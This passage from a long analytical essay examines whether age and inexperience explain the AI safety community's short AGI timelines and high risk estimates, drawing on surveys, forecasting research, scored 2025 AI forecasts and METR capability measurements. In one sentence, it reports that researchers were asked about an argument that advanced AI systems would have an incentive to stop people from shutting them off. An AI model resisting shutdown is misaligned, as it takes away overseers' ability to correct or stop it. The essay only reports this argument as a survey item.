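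Money is also an obstacle. The organisations in the BlueDot Impact study were small and could not match the salaries of large technology companies. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships, the main way in, suit people starting their careers, and that it is unreasonable to ask an established professional to quit a job and take a large pay cut for three months with no promise of work afterwards. A reader of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) wished for more openings that did not require moving away for months.

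Applying directly for jobs can take months. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of tests, for a job managing a small team. Seven interviewees had reached a point where they felt they could not keep trying, and five had started their own projects instead.

A commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggested that these obstacles usefully select for commitment, but conceded that family responsibilities could stop even a very committed person. Older people are more likely to have such responsibilities, so selecting people who will go without a salary also favors the young.

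The interviews do not show that experienced applicants fare worse than young ones. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after the interviewers published an article about the problem, which probably attracted people with a grievance, and the interviewers had no comparison group of younger applicants. Many of the research fellowships that Zurek examined accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so most young applicants are rejected too. Some rejections of experienced people may also be correct. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in trial work, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled.

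### Does seniority stand in for outside knowledge?

The two interviewers concluded from their first round that employers who ask for senior people are using seniority as a proxy for knowledge of how businesses, government institutions and other professions work. If that is right, the community's problem is insularity, and recruiting older people would help only to the extent that they brought such knowledge.

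The idea that people can gain useful knowledge without years of experience holds up well for government work. The employers MATS Research interviewed evidently agreed, since they suggested placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Such a placement can teach a 25-year-old how a committee works without making them senior.

Two decades in banking or the civil service would not teach someone to supervise AI safety research, which requires judging which projects are worth doing and noticing when a junior colleague is going wrong. Senior engineers are an intermediate case. They learn their trade outside the community, but employers value their deep engineering experience more than their familiarity with another industry.

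Employers disagree about what experience managers need. One interviewee argued that a research manager needs a background close to research, and another that a competent senior person can pick up the context in weeks. At least one case supports the second view, that of a senior professional with no experience of AI safety who learned enough within weeks to make a large difference at one organisation. A commenter who had run a small AI safety group doubted that weeks would be enough without a great deal of individual mentoring. The participant with the most direct experience of hiring looked for previous work in the non-profit sector, a more specific criterion than seniority.

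## Whether younger people expect AI sooner and fear it more

The second step of the argument claims that youth or inexperience causes the community's views. If so, younger and less experienced people should hold those views more often than older people in similar positions. Surveys of effective altruists, AI researchers and the American public have had mixed results. Younger people are more worried in some surveys and no different in others, and for several years younger Americans were clearly less worried than older ones. There is very little evidence that younger people expect AGI much sooner.

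### Age and priorities within effective altruism

The EA Survey asks people how much of the movement's resources each cause should receive. In 2022 about 3,000 people answered, and the organisers combined their ratings into one score for "longtermist" causes, such as reducing the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and another for "neartermist" causes, such as global poverty and mental health. Younger respondents leaned further towards the longtermist causes, even after the organisers used multiple regression to control for gender, ethnicity, country, student status, engagement with EA and the year they got involved.

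This is the best evidence from inside the community for the critics' view. The regression controlled for the year of joining, so the result cannot simply reflect a difference between newcomers and veterans. Being a student made little difference, so campus life probably doesn't explain it.

But giving AI risk priority as a cause is different from fearing it. Older respondents were also less likely to agree that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, or to feel comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a very large benefit. A 50-year-old and a 25-year-old could both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and the 50-year-old could still prefer to buy malaria nets because they will almost certainly work. The 2022 result may therefore reflect people's attitudes to long shots more than their beliefs about AI.

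Engagement was more strongly associated with priorities than age was. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their top rating only to longtermist causes, compared with 26% of the less engaged. One reader of the results objected that the survey defines engagement largely by direct work on EA causes, so it counts equally committed people with careers outside EA as less engaged, and these people may well care more about global health. If so, part of the association comes from the definition.

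In 2024, when about 1,850 people rated the causes, engagement was again the strongest predictor. The organisers also asked respondents to divide EA's resources between broad categories. Highly engaged people gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and less engaged people gave 29.7%, while age had no substantial effect. The organisers did not recalculate the 2022 scores, and they warn against treating the new categories as a replacement for them. It is therefore unclear whether the age difference faded or the new question was worse at detecting it.

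### Age and career stage among AI researchers

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field. Gates put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Gates estimated the researchers' ages from their graduation dates and found no clear relationship between age and how soon they expected advanced AI. Those who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a couple of years younger than those who accepted them.

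Other results from the interviews also count against the idea that AI risk is a beginner's worry. Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much a scientist has published and how often others cite that work. Those who accepted the arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities. More senior researchers were also more likely to have heard of AI safety and alignment. Some of these patterns could be due to chance, because Gates compared many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons.

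A larger sample suggests the opposite. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a series of surveys that the research group sends to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* divided the 738 respondents to the 2022 survey by career stage. Those with five years of experience or less rated the risks from advanced AI higher than more senior researchers did. Gates, comparing this with the interviews, noted that the difference was in the same direction on three questions but varied in size.

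The same analysis cites Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, who had discussed AI safety with more than 100 academics and also found the less experienced ones more sympathetic. Doctoral students may simply be more receptive to a fellow student. The analysis describes its results as directional and not rigorously tested.

Even if the career-stage difference is real, it could be a cohort effect. Researchers with five years of experience in 2022 entered the field around 2017, when neural networks were already beating earlier methods at many tasks, while those with 25 years of experience had seen periods when progress fell well short of promises.

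On timelines, the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey is more informative, since 2,778 researchers took part. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither their years in the field nor their citation counts had a significant effect on their forecasts. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of such machines had moved 13 years earlier since the previous round, from 2060 to 2047, while the typical researcher had grown only about one year older. Recent events therefore mattered much more than seniority.

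Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median 9% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. On a related question, the survey's organisers caution that worry may have led people to think about the subject, rather than the other way round.

All these results are old by the standards of AI, and none of the more recent expert surveys appears to report timelines by age. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey that linked low familiarity with low concern, compares professional groups. Of its respondents, 66.3% were academic researchers, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% worked in AI safety. The industry professionals varied more than the safety researchers in how quickly they wanted to build AGI, but these groups don't separate younger from older people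 in the same job.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a set of forecasts for 2025 in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* It described the forecasters as a group as "junior AI professionals". Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. This fits the critics' view that young people expect advanced AI soon and fear what it will do. But people who volunteer to forecast AI progress are probably more excited or worried about it than most, and without a group of senior professionals recruited in the same way, we can't tell how much being junior affected the forecasters' views.

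### Age and fear among the public

Polls of the public cover far more people of every age. They can show whether younger people in general fear AI more, though not what members of the AI safety community think. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports how many American adults feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, a question the Pew Research Center has asked every year since 2021.

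| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2024, the oldest group was 20 points more likely than the youngest to be mainly concerned about AI. By 2026 the difference was four points, and people aged 50 to 64 were the least worried group. Concern among under-30s rose by 16 points in those two years. Youth can't explain that rise, because under-30s were about the same age in both years, so something in that period affected young adults in particular.

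Concern about jobs is a likely reason younger people fear AI more. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to McClain and Park, compared with 63% of people aged 65 and over in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs. In Europe, a European Commission survey reported by The Next Web (2026) found that younger, lower-income and less-educated workers feared displacement most. A 23-year-old looking for a first job has more at stake than a pensioner and could reasonably be more worried.

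Whether young people seem more pessimistic about AI than their elders depends heavily on which hope or fear the pollster asks about. Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson (2026) found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that adults under 30 were the most sceptical about AI's future, even though most of them use chatbots. But in YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), 45% of under-30s thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over.

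Polls about extinction come closest to the community's own concern. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Among adults under 30, 60% were at least somewhat concerned, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. But in Pew's figures for the same year, the under-30s were much less likely than the over-65s to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. Young adults' greater worry about extinction apparently did not extend to everyday AI, so the YouGov poll supports the critics less strongly than it would alone.

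YouGov also asked about other ways humanity might end. The age gap was about as large for asteroid impacts, alien invasion, climate change, an act of God and a worldwide inability to have children, but there was no gap for nuclear weapons or world war. Young Americans may well worry more about AI for the same reason they worry more about asteroids and aliens, which presumably has nothing to do with how well they understand machine learning. Critics could argue that young people are generally more ready to fear unfamiliar catastrophes, but this explanation has not been tested on people who work on AI.

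Some of the gap can be explained without this mechanism. The under-30s were more likely than older people to think that humanity would end within ten years (30% against 13%), but the two groups differed more in how concerned they were about extinction than in how likely they thought it was. That makes sense if people worry mainly about what will happen to them. If a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old both see a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2060, the 25-year-old has more reason to worry because he or she is more likely to be alive then. Critics who treat greater fear as evidence of worse judgement need to show that the groups estimate the probabilities differently, because people with identical estimates can worry by different amounts.

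Polls provide less evidence about career experience, but YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a survey from early 2026, found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry. The question was not specifically about AI, and "the technology industry" can include receptionists as well as engineers. Still, if practical experience of technology reliably reduced such fears, the second figure should be lower than the first.

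### Hinton, LeCun and the trouble with famous examples

People who reject the argument from youth often point to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. In 2023, at 75, Hinton left Google to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and he has since put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. Bengio is also alarmed. People who think the danger is exaggerated can point to LeCun, who spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist and has called such fears preposterous.

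The three men have similar credentials and several decades of experience each. LeCun, who once worked as a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's laboratory, is less worried than Hinton although he is more than 12 years younger. So neither youth nor technical inexperience can explain why these three disagree.

This is almost no evidence of what researchers in general think. Imagine a field with 10,000 junior and 10,000 senior researchers, in which 60% of the juniors and 30% of the seniors are alarmed. The seniors would be half as likely to be alarmed, as the critics suppose, yet journalists would still have 3,000 alarmed seniors to interview. They would probably ignore the 4,000 unalarmed juniors, because a famous scientist who warns against his own life's work makes a better story than an unknown one with no strong opinion. Prominent cases are therefore a particularly poor sample.

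Hinton's change of mind is a little more informative than his present opinion, because he was barely older or more experienced than he had been a year or two before. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, and he dropped that estimate after seeing what the newest language models could do.

### How much of the gap a difference in age could explain

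The size of any composition effect is a matter of arithmetic. Demographers, who use the method to compare death rates between populations of different ages, split the gap between two groups' averages into two parts:

gap = Σ (difference in age shares × average view at that age) + Σ (average age share × difference in view at that age).

The symbol Σ means that the results for all age bands are added together. "Average" means halfway between the two groups. The first sum is the composition effect, the part of the gap that comes from one group having more young people. The second is the part that would remain if both groups had the same mix of ages.

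Suppose that 65% of the community is under 35, compared with 25% of a reference group of other AI experts, and that their average timelines are as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Share under 35 | Years to AGI, under 35 | Years to AGI, 35 and over | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 65% | 8 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Reference group | 25% | 20 | 24 | 23.0 |

The community expects AGI 14.3 years sooner. Young people have shorter timelines in both groups, so the critics are right that age matters to some extent. The composition effect is

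(0.65 − 0.25) × 14 + (0.35 − 0.75) × 17 = −1.2 years,

where 14 is halfway between 8 and 20, and 17 is halfway between 10 and 24. The rest of the gap is

0.45 × (8 − 20) + 0.55 × (10 − 24) = −13.1 years.

Age mix therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 14.3 years, or about 8%. Using the midpoint is a convention. Using only the reference group's views would give 1.6 years, and using only the community's would give 0.8, but either way most of the gap is between people of the same age.

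Age differences between the groups could explain this whole gap only if people under 35 expected AGI nearly 36 years sooner than older people in the same group. The community expects AGI in 8.7 years on average, so its younger members would have to believe that AGI arrived almost four years ago.

Real data allow only a rough version of this calculation. In February 2026, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033 among 59 people at a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median that spring of 2050 among a panel of AI experts and 2047 among the panel's superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The gap between the leaders and the experts is about 17 years.

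If the share of young people were 40 percentage points higher among the leaders than on the panel, as in the invented example, age mix could account for the gap only if young people expected AGI more than 40 years sooner than their elders. Nothing in the AI Impacts surveys suggests a difference that large. The real difference in the share of young people is also probably smaller than 40 points, because the leaders of a field are seldom its youngest members.

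The two groups answered different questions, though. The leaders gave a date for AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. The experts estimated when most of the panel would agree that an affordable system could outperform very good professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, assuming that this happened before 2100. Some leaders said they gave later dates because of physical work, so the gap might have been wider if they had been asked only about non-physical jobs, but the experts' definition was more demanding in other ways. The figures are also medians, to which the formula applies only approximately, and neither group's ages are known. The conclusion that age mix explains little of the gap depends less on the exact figures than on how implausibly large the age difference would have to be.

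The leaders' views may not represent everyone's, either. AE Studio found that most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years, although they thought their peers did.

Even if the composition effect is small, youth could still have influenced the community's timelines. If the founders adopted short timelines at 20 because they were young and impressionable, and everyone who joined later, at whatever age, learned those timelines from them, the 50-year-olds would now have timelines as short as the 25-year-olds. None of the gap would then be attributed to age mix under the formula. Critics who make this claim need historical evidence about how the community's beliefs spread, because its present average age can't establish that.

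### Beliefs that shape careers

Short timelines may result from inexperience, but they can also cause it. A student who starts a five-year doctorate expecting AGI in 30 years would have 25 years to use the degree before AGI arrives, while a student who expects AGI in six years would have only one. The second student has a good reason to skip the doctorate and look for a job in AI safety straight away. So does a young civil servant with the same expectation who has been told that real responsibility comes after a decade. A survey would record both as inexperienced people with short timelines, although the timelines came first.

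The same thing can happen to sceptics. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has good reason to finish their doctorate, take a conventional job and stay in it. If they were surveyed twenty years later, they would be an experienced person with long timelines, and readers might attribute their view to their experience even though they held it beforehand.

Reverse causation could produce a link between short timelines and limited work experience, because beliefs about AI can affect how many years a person has worked. It could not by itself make young people in the general population expect AGI sooner than old people, because beliefs can't affect when a person was born. It could still lower the average age of the community, since people who think time is short will join at 22 instead of waiting until they are 35.

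Nobody seems to have measured how often people leave a degree or career because they expect AGI soon. Some MATS fellows have no degree yet, but they may be taking part between terms. Asking members why they left a degree or career would be a start, though people tend to remember their past decisions as more principled than they were. A better study would ask a large group of students when they expect AGI, then check several years later whether those who expected it soonest were more likely to have dropped out or changed direction.

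### Who joins and who answers

A selection effect could give the community short timelines and high estimates of risk even if its members were all 55.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Before it began, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. The study names the audience's decision to attend as a likely reason for the difference, though a critic might attribute it to impressionable students because the event took place at a university. The study also mentions a change in the question's wording, a different way of recording answers and more than two years of progress in AI.

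Selection can also hide an effect of age. Older people usually give up more to join the community, so a 24-year-old might join if they believed AGI would arrive within 20 years, and a 48-year-old only if convinced it would arrive within ten. Older members would then have shorter timelines than younger ones, even if age made no difference to beliefs in the wider population. If youth did shorten timelines, a survey of members could miss the effect, because only the most worried older people would have joined. Finding no age difference inside the community is therefore weaker evidence against the critics than it appears.

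The experts that critics compare the community with are also self-selected, since only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the survey would overstate concern among AI researchers in general and make the community look less unusual than it is. AI Impacts argues that this effect is small. Its invitation did not mention risk, and only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which gives a rough upper limit on the share who could have come from the AI safety community. Among respondents who had given the matter little or no thought, the median estimate of the risk was still 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

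That is good evidence against the claim that the headline result came from people already worried about AI, but it does not rule out smaller distortions. For example, women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. The organisers expect this had a limited effect, because women made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

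### The Maes–Garreau claim

Another explanation for people's timelines is their age. In 2007 the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed that people tend to predict that a technology they long for will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that her colleagues' predicted dates for uploading minds to computers tended to fall around their own seventieth birthdays.

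This idea does not support the argument from youth, though sceptics sometimes use it to dismiss AI forecasts as wishful thinking. Suppose that everyone expects to live to 85 and predicts that AGI will arrive that year. In 2026, a 65-year-old would predict AGI in 2046 and a 25-year-old would predict it in 2086. Young people would have much longer timelines than old people, which is the opposite of what the critics' argument requires. If the average ages of the two bands in the earlier example were 27 and 50, the community's larger share of young people would make its average timeline about nine years longer than the reference group's.

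In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who both belonged to the AI safety community, tested the Maes–Garreau claim on 95 predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from the 1950s. If the claim were true, the predicted dates should have clustered near the ends of the predictors' expected lifespans. Armstrong and Sotala compared each date with the predictor's remaining life expectancy and found no such clustering.

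They did find that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whether made in the 1960s or the 2000s. A forecaster of any age might find that range attractive, because it is near enough to interest people and far enough away that the forecast won't soon be proved wrong.

The test is of limited use for judging today's forecasts. Kelly's claim was about technologies that people hope for, but many members of the community expect AGI to kill them. Almost everyone who forecasts AGI in 2033 can also expect to live past that date, so the forecast would fit the claim only for people who are already old.

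## Whether age and experience improve forecasts

The evidence that young people expect AGI much sooner than their elders is weak. Even if they did, the critics' third premise would need separate support, because a forecast of early AGI is wrong only if AGI arrives later than predicted. Testing the premise requires scoring forecasts and checking whether older or more experienced people do better. Psychologists have done roughly this for political forecasts and found little benefit from seniority. The record of scored AI forecasts is short, and nobody seems to have sorted it by the forecasters' age.

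### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years on the best-known study. He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he had answers to 82,361 questions by the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005.

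The experts studied in *Expert Political Judgment* typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes a one-in-three chance. Experts with more years of experience were no more accurate than those with fewer, and experts did no better in their own specialty than outside it.

Style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock found that "foxes", experts who draw on many smaller ideas, did better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. More famous experts also tended to be more overconfident. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of research on forecasting skill, gives a correlation of 0.33 between demand for an expert's opinions and the expert's overconfidence.

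Experts easily beat the Berkeley undergraduates whom Tetlock used as a comparison group, and Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, calls the students' performance "truly woeful". Critics of the AI safety community could point to this result, but the students were novices as well as young. Untrained people who read the newspapers did about as well as the experts on long-range questions. A moderate amount of knowledge seems to help a great deal, and further years seem to add little. A 26-year-old who has followed AI closely for six years has more in common with the newspaper readers than with the undergraduates.

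Tetlock's experts were all established professionals, so his study offers little evidence on whether people ten years into a career forecast better than people with no career. Experience may also help less in forecasting political events, which he studied, than technical ones.

### What predicted accuracy in later tournaments

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament between five university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped run the Good Judgment Project, which beat the other teams two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined 743 of the project's volunteers, who each made forecasts on up to 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date.

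They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is

(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08.

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over the possible outcomes would have scored 0.53 in this tournament, and the volunteers averaged 0.30.

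The strongest predictor of accuracy was how often people revised their forecasts, with a correlation of 0.49. Working in a team and spending longer on each question each had a correlation of 0.30. The correlation was 0.23 for scores on a test of abstract reasoning, about 0.2 for political knowledge, 0.17 for roughly an hour of training in probability, and 0.10 for open-mindedness. The volunteers' average age was 36, but Mellers and colleagues did not report whether age predicted accuracy.

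The later review by Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations with forecasting skill from 16 manuscripts, but none is for age or years of work. The closest measures are credentials, which had little relationship with accuracy. Among 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, the correlation between having an advanced degree and error was 0.01. A scientist's h-index, which tends to rise over a career, was unrelated to accuracy in one study of clinical trials and weakly associated with better accuracy in another. Doctors who had worked on a trial were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting its outcome than independent observers. Past accuracy was a much better predictor. When the reviewers split each person's questions into two random halves, the correlation between accuracy on the two halves was 0.74.

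Age could still have an effect, since the lack of a test doesn't rule one out. But the effect would have to be large to justify dismissing individuals' forecasts because of their age. If career experience correlated with accuracy at 0.2, as political knowledge did, someone one standard deviation below average in experience would still beat someone with average experience about 44% of the time.

### When experience produces good judgement

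Firefighters and nurses learn from experience, but political experts seem not to. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools, tried to explain this difference. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuition, while Klein had studied professionals whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

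"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, argues that experience produces skilled intuition only when a situation offers reliable clues to what will happen and people have enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Share traders fail the first condition, because any public clue to a share's future price should already have changed the price. Long-range political forecasting fails it too, according to the paper, because large historical developments are too complex to predict. Without both conditions, experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and they can't feel whether their confidence is justified.

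AI forecasting meets the conditions better for some questions than for others. Predicting next year's benchmark scores comes fairly close to meeting them. Progress on many tests has followed steady trends, companies release new models every few weeks, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. The economic effects of AI are less regular and take longer to measure. AGI would arrive only once, so forecasters have no earlier cases to practise on. They also could not learn from a correct forecast of human extinction, because none of them would survive it.

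There is therefore no special reason to trust a gut feeling about when AGI will arrive, whether it comes from a professor with 30 years in the field or a 25-year-old at an AI company who senses that it is close. For near-term questions, relevant experience should be measured by the number of forecasts a person has made and checked. Someone who has scored their own predictions every few months since 2022 may have had more useful practice than a senior researcher who has never written one down. Some members of the AI safety community have studied how to forecast well. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) reviewed the tournament research six years before *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote.

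Experience may even worsen judgment when people get little feedback. Mellers and colleagues cite an experiment in which intelligence analysts were more easily swayed than college students by the wording of a risky choice. One suggested reason is that the analysts had picked up bad habits in a job where they seldom learn whether they were right.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but many AI forecasts are made by extrapolating trends. In the research that first made Kahneman doubt expert judgement, simple statistical formulas were more accurate than experienced clinicians in almost every comparison. For the same reason, a junior analyst who extrapolates a good trend line might make better forecasts than a senior analyst who relies on intuition, as long as the trend continues.

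### Scoring the forecasts for 2025

The best set of scored AI forecasts comes from AI Digest's survey for 2025. Its 421 participants, whom Epoch AI described, were junior and mostly alarmed about AI. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. If youth and alarm distort judgement about AI, the distortion should show in this group's forecasts.

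The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. The starting scores on the five benchmarks include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was open.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
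| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did not generally exaggerate AI's progress. They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two. They predicted about half the actual revenue, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. Their worst overestimate was of public concern about technology, which they expected to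 be about three times as common as it was.

Participants also judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, an average of about 77% of these ranges contained it. The share was lowest for revenue, at 58%.

Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The later group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The result is only weak support for short timelines, because people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree largely about how much a high benchmark score means.

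None of this shows that inexperienced people forecast as well as experienced ones, because Epoch AI did not publish accuracy by experience. The organisers could probably calculate this, and by the percentages above, about 60 of the 421 participants had worked on AI for more than five years. But the comparison would be weak, because the survey had only 11 questions and one surprising AI model could push the answers to most of them in the same direction. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe picking out the best forecasters with 100 or more questions.

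No published dataset appears to link forecasters' age or career to their accuracy on AI. That leaves only comparisons between groups that differ in many ways besides age, including what they know, what they fear and which questions they chose to answer.

### Forecasts of longer tasks and faster research

METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to do it. In January 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast that month what it would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of more than about 40.

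Less than two months later, a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. But METR's tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the result did not prove the forecast wrong. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

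In early 2026 a LessWrong post, *METR time horizons*, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every

12 / log₂(10) ≈ 3.6 months.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found some capabilities still growing exponentially in its November update. This does not show whether the predicted slowdown has begun, because exponential growth can continue at a slower rate.

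Time horizons cover tasks whose answers a computer or a person can check. Newsroom America also reports that models did worse on METR's newer tests of judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give some support to sceptics who said that success at coding would not carry over to everything else.

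The community's most prominent scenario, *AI 2027*, has been both too fast and too slow. It describes AI speeding up AI research until the systems take over the work in 2027. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

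The evidence for that surprise is weak. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If 80% of the acceleration means 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, as the figures suggest, the bottom of the range gives 1.3^0.8 ≈ 1.2, which would be much less remarkable. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless all moved their forecasts for a fully automated AI researcher to 2027, mainly because of this report. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

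The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the *AI 2027* scenario was far too fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared it with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of research task that their AI systems complete 80% of the time. *AI 2027* implied tasks more than 100 times as long, and extrapolations from METR's chart were too high by factors of 33 and 41. Some of the gap probably exists because benchmark tasks are tidier than office work, and that part would remain even if the scenario had predicted the benchmarks perfectly.

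Lifland and Naam could both be right. A company might do research much faster by giving AI thousands of short tasks, long before AI can complete a year-long project alone. In that case, the scenario overestimated how long AI could work alone and underestimated how useful it would be on short tasks.

AI researchers in general have also changed their minds. In the AI Impacts surveys, their combined forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then jumped to 2047 in 2023. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, and good forecasters revise their forecasts in response to news. But a 13-year shift in one year suggests that progress had surprised the researchers, most of whom did not belong to the AI safety community.

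Epoch AI mentions a study in which both biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks. Neither experience in biology nor a proven forecasting record prevented the error.

The critics' third premise has little support where forecasts can be scored. The young and alarmed forecasters of 2025 did quite well, and more established groups made large errors, mostly underestimates. It is less certain whether these results apply to forecasts about AGI. Tetlock found a correlation of 0.53 between his experts' calibration on short-range and long-range questions, so skill at one probably carries over partly to the other. But his long-range questions were about politics, and estimates of extinction risk are even less like any forecasts that have been scored.

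### Veterans of earlier AI booms

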